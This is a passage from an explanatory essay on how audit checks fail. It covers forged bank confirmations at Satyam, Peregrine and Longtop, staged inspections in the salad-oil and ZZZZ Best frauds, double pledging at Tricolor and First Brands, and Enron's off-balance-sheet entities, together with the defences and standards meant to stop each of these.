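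The auditors' files contained confirmations from Bank of Baroda for only 12 of 34 quarters, and all of them had come through Satyam as photocopies of emails. The bank told SEBI it had never received a request from the auditors. Records submitted by one of the audit partners suggest that a Satyam employee in the United States wrote to the bank instead, received its replies by fax and forwarded confirmations to colleagues in India. On 30 September 2008 the books showed ₹1,783 crore in the account, but it held ₹51 crore.

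The rest of the money was supposedly in fixed deposits at five other banks. For these deposits, the auditors did receive some letters directly from the banks, and according to SEBI these gave the true balances. They also received forged letters through Satyam that matched its books. The table gives the deposits on 30 September 2008 and counts the direct replies over the six quarters ending on that date.

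| Bank | In Satyam's books (₹ crore) | Actually held (₹ crore) | Quarters with a direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | 613 | 1.3 | 1 of 6 |
| HDFC | 704 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| HSBC | 799 | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| ICICI | 725 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| BNP Paribas | 477 | 8.6 | 5 of 6 |

HSBC and BNP Paribas both replied directly to the auditors for September 2008. If SEBI is right about these replies, the auditors had genuine letters from the two banks showing almost no deposits, and letters from Satyam showing about ₹1,276 crore. They apparently presumed that each direct reply covered only one branch and that the remaining deposits were at other branches. Nothing in the direct replies indicated a partial balance, and SEBI found no sign that the auditors had asked the banks about it.

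The false letters themselves had defects. They gave the address of the bank's head office, although the auditors had written to a branch. Satyam supposedly had more than 20 deposits at each bank, but the letters gave a single total without deposit numbers, just as Citadelle's letter of April 2019 later omitted the account numbers. One letter from ICICI did not name the company whose balance it confirmed.

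The auditors' manual warned that a client could withhold or manipulate confirmations unless the replies came directly to the auditor. The SEC (2011) found that staff at PwC's Indian firms "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to Satyam and other clients. The PCAOB (2011) found that the two firms on the Satyam audit had let Satyam's management send the requests and bring back the replies, contrary to the firms' own audit plan. The firms paid the two American regulators $7.5 million in penalties and settled the PCAOB's case without admitting or denying its findings.

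SEBI went further and held that the auditors' negligence over eight years amounted to fraud. India's Securities Appellate Tribunal overturned that finding in 2019. In its ruling, published by Watchout Investors, the tribunal found no evidence that the auditors had colluded with Satyam's management, and noted Raju's statement that they had been kept in the dark. It described the failure to seek direct confirmation as at most a lapse in care. It held that the auditors were entitled to treat the statements as genuine because they were on bank letterhead and Satyam had a good reputation.

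The tribunal was deciding whether SEBI could punish the auditors for fraud, and its reasoning on that question is convincing because being careless doesn't amount to colluding. It is less convincing as an account of good auditing. The presumption that documents are genuine can excuse an auditor who accepts one skilful forgery, but not easily one who has two incompatible letters about the same bank and believes the one that came through the client.

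### Peregrine's post office box

The auditor of Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, mailed the confirmation request herself, but it still went to the fraudster.

American brokers must keep customers' money in separate accounts. Russell Wasendorf, who founded and owned the broker Peregrine, took more than $215 million from such an account at U.S. Bank over about two decades. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) against the bank, Wasendorf forged bank statements with Photoshop and inkjet printers. The account had held an average of $15.7 million since 2005, but Peregrine eventually reported more than $200 million. Wasendorf also rented a post office box in Cedar Falls to intercept letters meant for the bank.

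The auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, worked alone. The CFTC (2013) found that she posted the confirmation request herself but let Peregrine's accounting staff fill it in and address the envelope, so it went to Wasendorf's box. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature and returned the form with the balance she expected. The CFTC permanently barred her from practising before it.

Peregrine's other overseer was the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body. In May 2011 one of its confirmation forms did reach a banker at U.S. Bank, although it too carried the post office box address. She returned it to the NFA with the true balance of $7.1 million and gave Wasendorf a copy. He changed the figure to $218,650,550 and sent the form to the NFA himself. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a press account in which the NFA first received the low figure and, a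 few days later, a fax showing more than $200 million. It was unclear whether anyone followed up the first reply, and the fraud lasted another 14 months.

At both Satyam and Peregrine, the true reply arrived but had no effect. A reply that contradicts the books looks like a clerical mistake, perhaps the wrong branch or account, and a second reply that agrees with the books seems to correct it. To guard against this, an auditor has to treat the disagreement itself as the finding and call the bank on a number the company did not supply.

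In 2012 the NFA moved to electronic confirmation. Wasendorf resisted for months before consenting on 8 July, according to slides by Fox (2012) of Confirmation.com, whose platform the NFA used. Within 24 hours the NFA began receiving replies showing that the account had held about $6 million at the end of 2011, not the $220 million on the false statement. Wasendorf attempted suicide on 9 July and left a note confessing to the fraud. A court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

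Confirmation.com sells the service and so has a commercial interest in this account, but the CFTC's dates are consistent with it, and farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication, also credits the switch from paper to electronic statements. The platform sent the question to the bank without relying on an address from Peregrine, so it did not need to recognise a forgery. Wasendorf's months of refusal were also evidence of fraud, because a broker with $220 million in the bank loses nothing by letting the bank confirm it.

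### Longtop and the people inside the bank

Longtop Financial Technologies was a Chinese software company, listed in New York, that had banks among its customers. Its auditor was the Chinese firm of Deloitte, another of the world's four largest accounting networks. The bank confirmations were false even though, according to a commentary quoted by China Digital Times, Deloitte had obtained them directly from Longtop's banks, which PwC's firms had not done at Satyam.

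During the audit for the year to March 2011, Deloitte visited some of Longtop's banks. Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff* reproduces the resignation letter in which Deloitte reported its findings. Bank staff told the auditors that earlier confirmation replies were false and that the bank had no record of certain transactions. Deposit balances differed significantly from those in the books. The banks also reported large loans to Longtop that were missing from both the books and the earlier replies.

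On 17 May Deloitte began a second round of confirmations. Within hours, Longtop's officials, including its chief operating officer, stopped it. They called banks and claimed that Deloitte was not the company's auditor, seized confirmation papers on bank premises and threatened to stop Deloitte's staff leaving Longtop's offices with the audit files. Three days later the chairman, Jia Xiao Gong, told a Deloitte partner by phone that there had been "fake revenue in the past" and therefore fake cash. Jia blamed "senior management" but did not answer when asked how much was false or for how long. Deloitte gave no total for the missing money in its letter. It had issued unqualified opinions on Longtop's accounts for several years.

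Many people concluded that employees at local bank branches had lied for Longtop. RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011) reported that Deloitte had apparently sent its second round of confirmation requests to the banks' headquarters instead of the branches that had confirmed the cash before. This would explain the panic at Longtop, since a company with a friend at one branch is unlikely to have friends in every office of the bank.

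The resignation letter does not prove that the bank colluded, because it establishes that the earlier replies were false but not who wrote them. A corrupt bank employee may have written them, or someone may have intercepted the requests, as Wasendorf did, and answered in the bank's name. Better control of the post by Deloitte would have stopped an interceptor but not a bank employee. According to the law firm Orrick, a New York judge dismissed a shareholder suit against Deloitte in April 2013, finding that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the firm made misstatements or intended to deceive.

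According to CA NeWs Beta's *Auditors in China burned by cash balance scandals* (2011), Longtop was one of more than two dozen companies based in China that had disclosed auditor resignations or accounting problems since March 2011, and many of the cases involved trouble confirming cash or receivables. The article also describes confirmations as a chore for the most junior staff, which is a poor arrangement because most of a balance sheet may depend on them. At Satyam, bank balances made up about 70 percent of all assets.

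### Five ways a confirmation fails

These cases, together with McKesson & Robbins and Wirecard, suggest five different failures. A remedy for one may be useless against another.

| Failure | Example | What stops it | What does not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Parmalat's letter, Satyam's deposit letters | A reply straight from the bank | Studying letterheads and signatures |
| False address | Peregrine's post office box | Contact details from a source outside the company | Posting the request oneself |
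| False respondent | McKesson's five Canadian suppliers | Independent evidence that the firm exists and does the business claimed | Direct delivery of the reply |
| Genuine respondent who lies | Bank employees at Longtop, if the suspicion is right | Asking another office of the same bank, or testing the asset itself | A secure channel |
| Genuine respondent who does not know | A trustee who passes on what others have told it | Asking whoever keeps the ledger | A second letter from the trustee |

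Most efforts to improve confirmations have addressed the first two problems, because they concern delivery. A false respondent is harder to deal with. The letters from McKesson's sham suppliers reached the auditors directly, as the rules now require. An inspectorate that asked chipmakers or utilities to confirm a declared inventory of AI chips would likewise have to know who controlled those respondents.

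An auditor who cannot trust a respondent's statements can use a challenge test, which demands an action that is possible only if the asset exists. The auditor might ask the wholesaler to move €10 million from its account to an account at another bank that the auditor has chosen at short notice. A corrupt clerk can write €20 million on a form but cannot easily send money that is not there. But a company with a rich accomplice could borrow the €10 million for a day, and a successful transfer does not verify the other half of the balance.

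Confirmations can also reveal what a company has left out. Deloitte learned of Longtop's unrecorded loans by talking to the company's banks, and the PwC manual described bank confirmations as possibly the only evidence that a company's list of its bank borrowing was complete. But confirmations will miss a loan if the company never mentioned the bank and the auditor doesn't know to ask it.

### When no reply comes

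Over the six quarters in the Satyam table, the auditors received 13 of the 30 direct replies that the five banks could have sent. EY likewise got little confirmation from Wirecard's ordinary customers for 2014. These two audits show that an auditor can issue an unqualified opinion with much of the evidence missing. They are no basis for estimating a general response rate, and both companies had reasons to obstruct replies.

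When a confirmation request gets no reply, auditing standards allow the auditor to use alternative procedures, such as checking later payments or reading bank statements. A manager on the Satyam audit testified that, without direct replies, the team had turned to bank statements, reconciliations and confirmations received through the company. A company that can keep a bank from replying can therefore steer its auditor from strong evidence towards documents it made itself. Alternative evidence is safe only if it also comes from outside the company.

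A reply that agrees with the books can still be false, because fraudsters know which figure the auditor expects and supply it. Peregrine's false confirmation matched its accounts exactly, whereas honest replies from customers and banks often differ from the books because of payments in transit or the date of an invoice.

### The current rules

The international standard, ISA 505, puts the auditor in control of the whole exchange. The auditor chooses the confirming party, designs the request, makes sure it is properly addressed and sends it. Its guidance includes testing the validity of at least some addresses before the requests go out, a step Veraja-Snelling missed. An auditor who doubts a reply must look for further evidence. However, ISA 505 mainly covers how to confirm, and does not require auditors to confirm every bank balance. PwC's Indian firms cited similar discretion in the Indian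 standard in their defence. SEBI replied that an auditor could not reasonably use it to skip confirming the largest asset on the balance sheet.

In the United States, the PCAOB (2023) replaced its confirmation standard with a stricter one, AS 2310, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The PCAOB explains that the old standard was more than 30 years old and predated most electronic communication. It required auditors to confirm receivables, a lesson from McKesson & Robbins, but not cash. The new standard, adopted twenty years after Parmalat, adds a requirement for cash held by third parties.

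According to CPA Practice Advisor (2023), auditors can meet the requirement either by confirming the balance or by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable external source maintains. For example, the auditor might look at the account in the bank's own system. There is then no letter that a forger could replace, but the auditor must still be sure that the website is the bank's and not a copy prepared by the client. SEBI criticised Satyam's auditors for not checking balances through internet banking, and they answered that nobody had shown Satyam had the service.

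The word "knowledgeable" matters most in a case like Wirecard's. An auditor could comply with the rule in form only, using a letter from Citadelle, because the auditor still judges whether a trustee counts as knowledgeable.

The SEC notes that the new standard covers both paper and electronic confirmations. Electronic platforms prevent a client from giving the auditor a false address for the bank, because the operator checks in advance who answers for each bank and the auditor picks the bank from the operator's directory. Security then depends on how carefully the operator admits respondents. A directory of large banks is fairly easy to check, but if trustees, payment processors and warehouse owners can join too, a front company may be able to register under its own name and send false answers directly to the auditor through the secure platform. The client also still has to consent, which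 Wasendorf delayed doing, and a bank employee can enter a false balance in a web form as easily as on paper.

### Forgeries made with AI

Parmalat's forgers used a scanner and Wasendorf used Photoshop, so amateurs could forge convincing bank documents long before image generators existed. AI removes most of the remaining effort. It probably helps forgers more with large sets of documents than with single letters, because people who forge many documents tend to give themselves away through repetition or inconsistency.

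*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes a 1999 case at British Nuclear Fuels' Sellafield plant. Instead of measuring batches of nuclear fuel pellets, quality-control workers copied completed inspection spreadsheets and changed the lot and batch numbers. Each sheet looked normal by itself, and the fraud was discovered only when an inspector noticed that successive lots had suspiciously similar data. The company paid about £40 million in compensation. With a language model, the workers could have produced new, plausible measurements for every lot. The writer of Citadelle's letters could likewise have used a model to check each new letter against the earlier ones.

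Software can also look for forgeries, for instance by examining a file's editing history. Thorne and Collins mention a Harvard professor whose fabricated research data was discovered through the internal structure of the Excel files, and Rödl & Partner found the name "Oliver" in Citadelle's PDFs in a similar way. But a forger can remove such traces by printing a document and scanning it, which leaves the scanner's history instead of the editor's.

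When forgeries are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 documents through a program, ten of them are forged, and the program catches 90 percent of forgeries while wrongly flagging 2 percent of genuine documents. It will flag nine forgeries and about 200 genuine documents, so only about one alarm in 23 will be real. An auditor under time pressure may start to dismiss the alarms. Such a program may still be the best option for checking a million small invoices, but a company usually keeps its cash at a limited number of banks, and the auditor can ask each of them.

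AI can also interfere with the telephone calls that auditors often use to check written replies, because software can now imitate a voice. An auditor who calls a number printed on a forged letter may hear a convincing imitation of a bank manager. The defence is to find the bank's number without the company's help, as Peregrine's auditor needed to do against forgeries made with an inkjet printer.

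## Physical inspection: staged sites and goods counted twice

Auditors rank their own observation above any document because forging a letter about a warehouse is easier than filling the warehouse with goods, which takes money and lorries. An auditor who counts 200 infusion pumps in aisle 14 of the medical-equipment wholesaler's warehouse can be confident that 200 objects resembling infusion pumps are there at that moment, but the wholesaler's management claims a good deal more than that in its balance sheet.

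### What a count leaves open

The boxes might hold empty casings, or pumps that hospitals have returned as faulty. The auditor can check this fairly easily by opening a few boxes and switching the pumps on, provided the auditor picks the boxes. These tests can't establish ownership, and a pump that the wholesaler has promised to a bank as security for a loan looks like any other.

A count also covers only one moment. The auditor may have counted the same pumps yesterday in another of the wholesaler's warehouses, or a friendly competitor may have lent them for a few days. Auditors often can't do the count on the exact date of the balance sheet. If they find 200 pumps on 10 January, and the records show that 50 have left and 30 have arrived since 31 December, they calculate a year-end stock of 200 + 50 − 30, or 220. They counted the 200 themselves, but the 50 and the 30 come from the company's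 records, so a forged shipping note can inflate the year-end figure even if the count was correct.

### Salad oil, 1963

Commodity dealers often borrow against goods in storage, and the lender wants someone it trusts to vouch for the goods. From 1944 American Express offered this service through a warehousing subsidiary. According to Time's *The Man Who Fooled Everybody*, the subsidiary stored and inspected vegetable oil for dealers and was liable if the oil behind its warehouse certificates was missing. One customer, Anthony "Tino" De Angelis, paid it up to $20,000 a week.

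De Angelis's company, Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining Corporation, kept its oil in an old petroleum depot in Bayonne, New Jersey. AgWeb's *Soybean Stunner* reports that there were roughly 150 tanks, some more than 50 feet high. Measuring a tank's contents required someone to climb to the top and lower a weighted tape through the hatch. Often one of De Angelis's men climbed up and shouted down to the American Express inspector that the tank was 90 percent full, though many of the tanks were empty. The inspector was standing next to the tank but had only the word of the company he was inspecting.

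An inspector who climbed up himself could still be misled, because some tanks held water under a thin layer of oil. A tape measures the depth of a liquid but doesn't identify it. Because oil floats, an inspector who looked through the hatch or took a sample from the surface would have found only oil. A sample from near the bottom would have shown water.

Pipes also connected the tanks, so De Angelis's men could pump oil from a tank the inspectors had finished with into one they had not yet reached. If there were three tanks and only enough oil to fill one, an inspector who measured one tank a day and tested each sample properly could still record three full tanks of genuine oil.

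In the fourth trick, De Angelis stole blank American Express receipts and forged others, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*. Even a perfect inspection of the oil would have missed these, because the inspectors would have compared the tanks with the receipts that American Express knew it had issued. To find the forgeries, someone had to collect the receipts that lenders held and add them up.

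By the end, Allied was supposed to have $150 million of oil as collateral but had about $6 million, according to The Reformed Broker's *Warren Buffett vs the Salad Oil Swindler, November 1963* (2013). De Angelis would have had to show every gallon 25 times to produce that gap by pumping alone, so the water, the false readings and the forged receipts probably accounted for much of it. Lenders and inspectors could also have noticed the problem in an afternoon, without visiting Bayonne, by checking his reported holdings against Department of Agriculture figures. The Reformed Broker points out that he reported more vegetable oil than those figures showed for the entire United States. The check would have exposed De Angelis only because he claimed so much, and would have missed a fraudster who claimed a twentieth of the national stock.

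Soybean prices fell sharply in November 1963, and Allied went bankrupt after losing heavily on the futures market. Accounts differ on whether inspectors acting on a tip or the bankruptcy receivers first discovered the fraud. Fifty-one companies had lent De Angelis money. He was later sentenced to twenty years in prison.

American Express's subsidiary had financial reasons not to inspect closely. Fortune (2024) reports that, as of 1960, it had made money in only 10 of the previous 19 years. An unprofitable firm has little to spend on extra inspectors and may hesitate to offend a customer who pays $20,000 a week. Its liability for any missing oil ought to have made it careful, but evidently did not make up for poor measurements.

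### ZZZZ Best's building in Sacramento

Unlike De Angelis, who had tanks, Barry Minkow had to find a building to show his auditors. Minkow founded the Californian carpet-cleaning company ZZZZ Best as a teenager. He claimed that it earned most of its money by restoring buildings after fires and floods, paid for by insurers. During his trial he formally admitted that this business was "virtually entirely fictitious" and that 26 job sites between San Diego and Tempe, Arizona, did not exist as such, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Witness Says Minkow Stashed Money, Spent Freely as End Drew Near*.

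The company's first auditor, George Greenspan, relied on paperwork. He confirmed the restoration contracts with Tom Padgett of Interstate Appraisal Services and reviewed scores of documents on payments to a supplier, Marbil Marketing. Minkow's accomplices controlled both firms. Paul Clikeman, an accounting professor, writes that Greenspan thought he had to verify that ZZZZ Best accounted for the restoration jobs properly, not that anyone had done the work. He gave a clean opinion on the 1986 accounts, in which nearly half of the revenue was invented. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the restoration business at 90 percent of revenue, presumably at a later stage.

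Ernst & Whinney, ZZZZ Best's second auditor and a forerunner of Wirecard's auditor EY, asked to see the large sites. According to the course slides *ZZZZ Best*, Minkow at first refused. His associates then found and rented a large site in Sacramento, put up company signs and paid a security guard to greet the auditors as if he worked for ZZZZ Best. The auditors also accepted a confidentiality agreement that barred follow-up calls to the contractors, the insurers, the building's owner or anyone else involved in the project.

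The auditors toured a real building, but the tour couldn't show whether an insurer had hired ZZZZ Best to restore it. The signs and the guard suggested that one had, though ZZZZ Best could have arranged both itself. A call to the owner might have exposed the fraud, and the agreement prohibited it. Minkow could present the restriction as ordinary business discretion, since insurers and building owners do value privacy. An auditor can reasonably promise not to publish an address, but an auditor who promises not to check what happened there sees little more than what the company chooses to show.

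Minkow also controlled when the visit took place and which site the auditors saw. His initial refusal gave his associates time to find a building and stage it. If the auditors had asked for the full list of 26 sites, picked one themselves and driven there the next morning, he would have had to stage all 26 in advance or hope they picked a staged one. With one staged site and a random choice, the chance of their picking it would have been 1 in 26. EY's later visits to Wirecard's partners had a similar weakness, because the hosts chose which parts of their computer systems to show.

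The tour had only made the fraud more believable. Ernst & Whinney resigned in 1987 without completing a full audit. The Los Angeles Times' *Ernst & Whinney quit as auditor to...* (1987) reports that the firm left because of allegations that a major restoration contract did not exist and concerns about ZZZZ Best's internal controls. The firm deserves some credit for leaving, though it did so after someone else had raised the alarm.

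### Real assets, too many owners

A company can also show inspectors a genuine asset that it has already promised to somebody else. When a borrower pledges an asset, the lender may seize and sell it if the borrower doesn't pay. Suppose the wholesaler pledges its €40 million of stock to one bank for a €30 million loan, then pledges the same stock to a second bank for another €30 million. Each bank sends someone to count the stock, and both find all of it. If the wholesaler fails, €40 million of goods has to cover €60 million of loans. Neither bank could have discovered the double pledging by counting again, because both counts were accurate.

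Invoices and loans are even easier to count twice, because they are not in any warehouse. Lenders usually work from a file that the borrower sends them. The best-known examples are now Tricolor and First Brands, two American companies that went bankrupt in September 2025.

Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money to buy. It then borrowed from banks against those loans and packaged some of them into bonds for investors. In *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion. According to the law firm Cadwalader, prosecutors allege that Tricolor's executives pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered data to make loans that lenders would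 have rejected look acceptable. The alleged $800 million gap therefore includes both loans counted twice and loans that should not have been counted at all.

The prosecutors also quote a secretly recorded call of 17 August 2025, after lenders began asking questions. Daniel Chu, Tricolor's founder and chief executive, allegedly said there would be a problem if lenders sent an auditor who said "pull this up on your screen". Jerome Kollar, the chief financial officer, agreed that this would be bad. If the prosecutors understood the call correctly, the executives were comfortable sending files to lenders but feared a visitor asking to see particular loans in the live system. A company can falsify a live system too, but it has to fabricate the loan, the payments and the customer's history before it knows which loan the visitor will name.

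First Brands, which sold car parts such as brakes, filters and wipers, raised money partly by selling its invoices to financing firms known as factors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, employees invented some invoices, raised the amounts on others and pledged some more than once. The prosecutors also allege that companies owned by First Brands' founder, Patrick James, borrowed from at least three lenders to buy inventory from First Brands, then pledged that inventory to the lenders as free of other claims. It was still on First Brands' own balance sheet, and First Brands' main lenders already had a claim on it. A lender could not have discovered that claim by counting the boxes in the warehouse.

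### Alleged, admitted and decided

Senior people at both Tricolor and First Brands have admitted fraud. Kollar and Ameryn Seibold, a finance executive at Tricolor, pleaded guilty in December 2025. David Goodgame, Tricolor's former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty on 24 June 2026 (Transport Topics, *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges*). At First Brands, Peter Andrew Brumbergs told a judge in January 2026 that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea*, 2026). Stephen Graham, the former chief financial officer, pleaded guilty to four counts in March and will testify for the prosecution (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers*, 2026). Charles Moore, who took over as chief executive, had already testified in bankruptcy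 court that he found fake invoices and double pledging within weeks of arriving (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands New CEO Says Managers Admit Firm Faked Invoices*, 2025).

Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, pleaded not guilty to an expanded indictment on 30 June 2026. The National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026) reports his lawyers' argument that Kollar has every incentive to implicate him, and that Kollar and Seibold damaged their own credibility by admitting to destroying records. The SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026) describes a civil case, added in August, over loans that Tricolor had allegedly pledged both to bond investors and to lenders. First Brands' founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward, another former executive there, have also pleaded not guilty.

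The courts have decided much less. Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge against Chu, of running a continuing financial crimes enterprise. The ruling lets a jury consider the charge but doesn't establish that the allegations are true. The judge had set Chu's trial for 19 October 2026, with 1 February 2027 as a backup date, and in late September Chu was still trying to exclude evidence from searches of his communications, according to Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case*. Truck Parts & Service's *Former First Brands execs released from home confinement* (2026) reports that the James brothers' trial is expected to start in February 2027. Another judge dismissed a suit in which Tricolor's bondholders accused JPMorgan, Barclays and Fifth Third of ignoring signs of fraud.

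The guilty pleas make it very likely that fraud took place at both companies, and Brumbergs expressly admitted double pledging at First Brands. Executives hoping for a lighter sentence may exaggerate their boss's role, but they have little reason to invent a fraud they took part in. The claim that the founders directed the fraud and the prosecutors' totals are both still in dispute.

### Keeping goods still while counting them

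Auditors can keep stock from being moved and counted twice by counting everything at the same time. At Bayonne, if measuring and sampling a tank took 20 minutes, one inspector would have needed 50 hours for all 150 tanks, which would have left De Angelis several nights to pump oil between them. Twenty-five teams could have finished in two hours with the same total labour, but the inspection firm would have had to find 25 trained teams for one morning, and the refinery would have had to stop pumping while they worked. A simultaneous count would be far more disruptive for a company with warehouses in thirty countries. Auditors can limit the disruption by counting simultaneously only at sites close enough for goods to travel between them before the count ends.

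Inspectors can use seals instead of measuring every tank at the same time. They measure one tank, close its valves and hatch with numbered seals that break if anyone opens them, and then move on to the next. If the seals are intact at the end, nobody has used those openings since the measurement. This lets one team do in a week what would otherwise take 25 teams a morning. However, the company can't use a sealed tank, so seals that last for months suit goods in long-term storage much better than a working refinery. Inspectors also have to return to check the seals, recognise counterfeits and know every way into the tank, because the company could move the contents through a pipe they missed. A seal also doesn't show whether the tank held water instead of the declared product when it was sealed.

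Surprise visits defend against staging, but how much notice is safe depends on how long the deception takes to prepare. Minkow's associates had to find and rent a building, so a day's notice might have been short enough. De Angelis could move oil in hours, and calling out a false reading took no preparation. An auditor learns little by arriving unannounced at the one site the client always shows, and may learn more by giving a few hours' notice of the visit but naming the site only on arrival in the city.

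Surprise visits also burden honest companies. Staff must stop work to escort the visitors, a site with dangerous machinery or secret work can't always admit strangers at once, and the auditor may travel a long way only to find that the manager with the keys is away. Auditors also need a right of entry agreed in advance, since otherwise the company can refuse, as Minkow did. A refusal is at least informative, as Wasendorf's was at Peregrine.

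### Telling one item from another

An inspector who can tell items apart does not have to count them all at once. If the wholesaler's pumps have serial numbers, an inspector who sees pump 1047 in Hamburg on Monday and in Munich on Wednesday can tell that it is the same pump. The method doesn't work for oil, since one gallon is like another. It could work for AI chips, which inspectors might otherwise count twice if they were moved between data centers.

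A number identifies an object only if the number is hard to move or copy. A fraudster can stick the same label on two pumps, or move labels from old machines to empty casings, so the inspector has to check that the number belongs to that particular object. Engraving the number on a part that the pump can't run without is better than printing it on the box, but the inspector may have to dismantle the pump to read it. The inspector also needs to keep the numbers and compare them. American cars already carry unique identification numbers, which Tricolor's lenders could in principle have used to match loans across their files. But each lender had only its own file, so it couldn't see when a number also appeared in another lender's file.

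Lenders can solve that problem with a shared registry. Before lending against an invoice, a lender enters it and learns whether another lender has already claimed it. American lenders file public notices of their claims, but a notice often covers a whole class of assets, such as all of a company's receivables, without listing individual invoices. A registry that lists every invoice would catch more double pledging, but it would also show competitors a company's customers and prices unless the operator stores only coded fingerprints of the invoices. However, changing a single digit of the invoice number produces a different fingerprint, so the duplicate looks new.

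The registry also has to include every lender. At First Brands, the alleged second set of inventory loans went to companies outside the group, and the main lenders did not know about them. If a lender doesn't join, perhaps because it lends abroad or wants to avoid the fee, the same asset can still be pledged twice. A registry also would not expose an invented invoice that First Brands sold only once. Someone would have to ask the customer, which brings back the difficulties of external confirmation.

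### Where the scallop boats had been

Some stock is almost impossible to count. Zhangzidao, a seafood company listed in Shenzhen, raised scallops on the sea floor off north-eastern China. Each month it expensed part of the cost of its scallops, based on the area of seabed its boats had harvested. If it recorded a smaller area than the boats had covered, its expenses fell, its profit rose, and scallops it had already sold stayed on its books. In early 2018 it announced huge losses and blamed them on scallops starving to death.

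The China Securities Regulatory Commission announced in June 2020 how it had tested those figures. The company had no daily records of where its boats had fished, so the regulator obtained several million satellite positions for its 27 harvesting boats. Two outside specialist firms used the data to reconstruct the boats' routes and work out which areas they had harvested over two years. The regulator concluded that Zhangzidao had turned a loss for 2016 into a profit by understating its costs, and that in 2017 it had written off scallops in areas its boats had already emptied.

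Investigators could rely on these positions because the boats had produced them during ordinary navigation, and Zhangzidao had not prepared them for its auditors. A boat's track doesn't show how many scallops were caught, so the specialists had to infer harvesting from the boats' movements. The method was also slow and needed a regulator with powers that auditors lack. A company that expected such a check could switch off the equipment or send boats over empty seabed, but it would have to pay for the fuel and keep the false routes consistent with its catch for years.

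## Completeness: what Enron kept out of its accounts

Enron mainly left real debts and losses out of its accounts, whereas Wirecard reported cash that did not exist. Enron put the debts and losses in special-purpose entities, separate legal entities that each served one transaction, and kept those entities out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew about many of these entities and advised Enron on how to account for them.

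Enron wanted its debt to look low because its energy-trading business depended on a good credit rating. But its new power plants and broadband networks took one to three years to bring in much cash. More borrowing would have endangered the rating, and issuing more shares would have reduced earnings per share, so Enron looked for outside entities that could borrow instead. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), management told the board's finance committee in October 2000 that about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion of assets was in affiliates outside its accounts. Companies could legally leave out an entity that met certain conditions, so the total alone does not prove wrongdoing.

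The fullest account of the entities comes from a committee of Enron's board. The committee's *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) drew on interviews with more than 65 people, but the committee could not compel anyone to talk, and several central figures refused. Andersen showed the committee only part of its working papers, and the committee interviewed none of Andersen's staff. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the firm had refused to cooperate, explaining that Enron had dismissed it while the interviews were still being set up (CNN Money, 2002).

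### The 3 percent rule

A company that controls another normally has to consolidate it, which means adding the other company's assets and debts to its own. In the late 1990s, American rules let a company leave out a special-purpose entity it had sponsored if an independent owner controlled the entity and invested equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets. Equity is money that is repaid only after the lenders, and the owner's equity had to stay at risk throughout. SEC staff regarded 3 percent as a minimum that might be too low for a risky entity.

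Suppose the medical-equipment wholesaler sells €20 million of its receivables to a special-purpose entity. A bank lends the entity €19.4 million and an outside investor puts in €0.6 million, exactly 3 percent of the total. The wholesaler uses the €20 million to pay down its own bank loan from €35 million to €15 million.

| € million | Before the sale | Entity left out | Entity consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|
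| Total assets | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Loans and debts to suppliers | 60 | 40 | 59.4 |
| Outside investor's stake | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Left for the owners | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The wholesaler appears to have cut its debts by a third. But if the investor had put in only €0.5 million, or had secretly received part of the money back, the entity's whole €19.4 million loan would belong on the wholesaler's balance sheet.

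The rule tightened earlier practice. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Enron Collapse* (2001), the SEC's chief accountant, Robert Herdman, said that sponsors had previously been willing to fund such entities entirely with loans. But the rule still let outsiders supply only 3 percent of the money while the sponsor guaranteed the loans that made up the rest.

### Chewco

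In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and arranged to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless Enron found a new independent partner, JEDI's debts would move onto its balance sheet.

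Andrew Fastow, soon to be Enron's chief financial officer, first proposed to run the new partner, Chewco, himself. Lawyers told him Enron would have to disclose this to its shareholders. Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow, took the role instead because he was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply.

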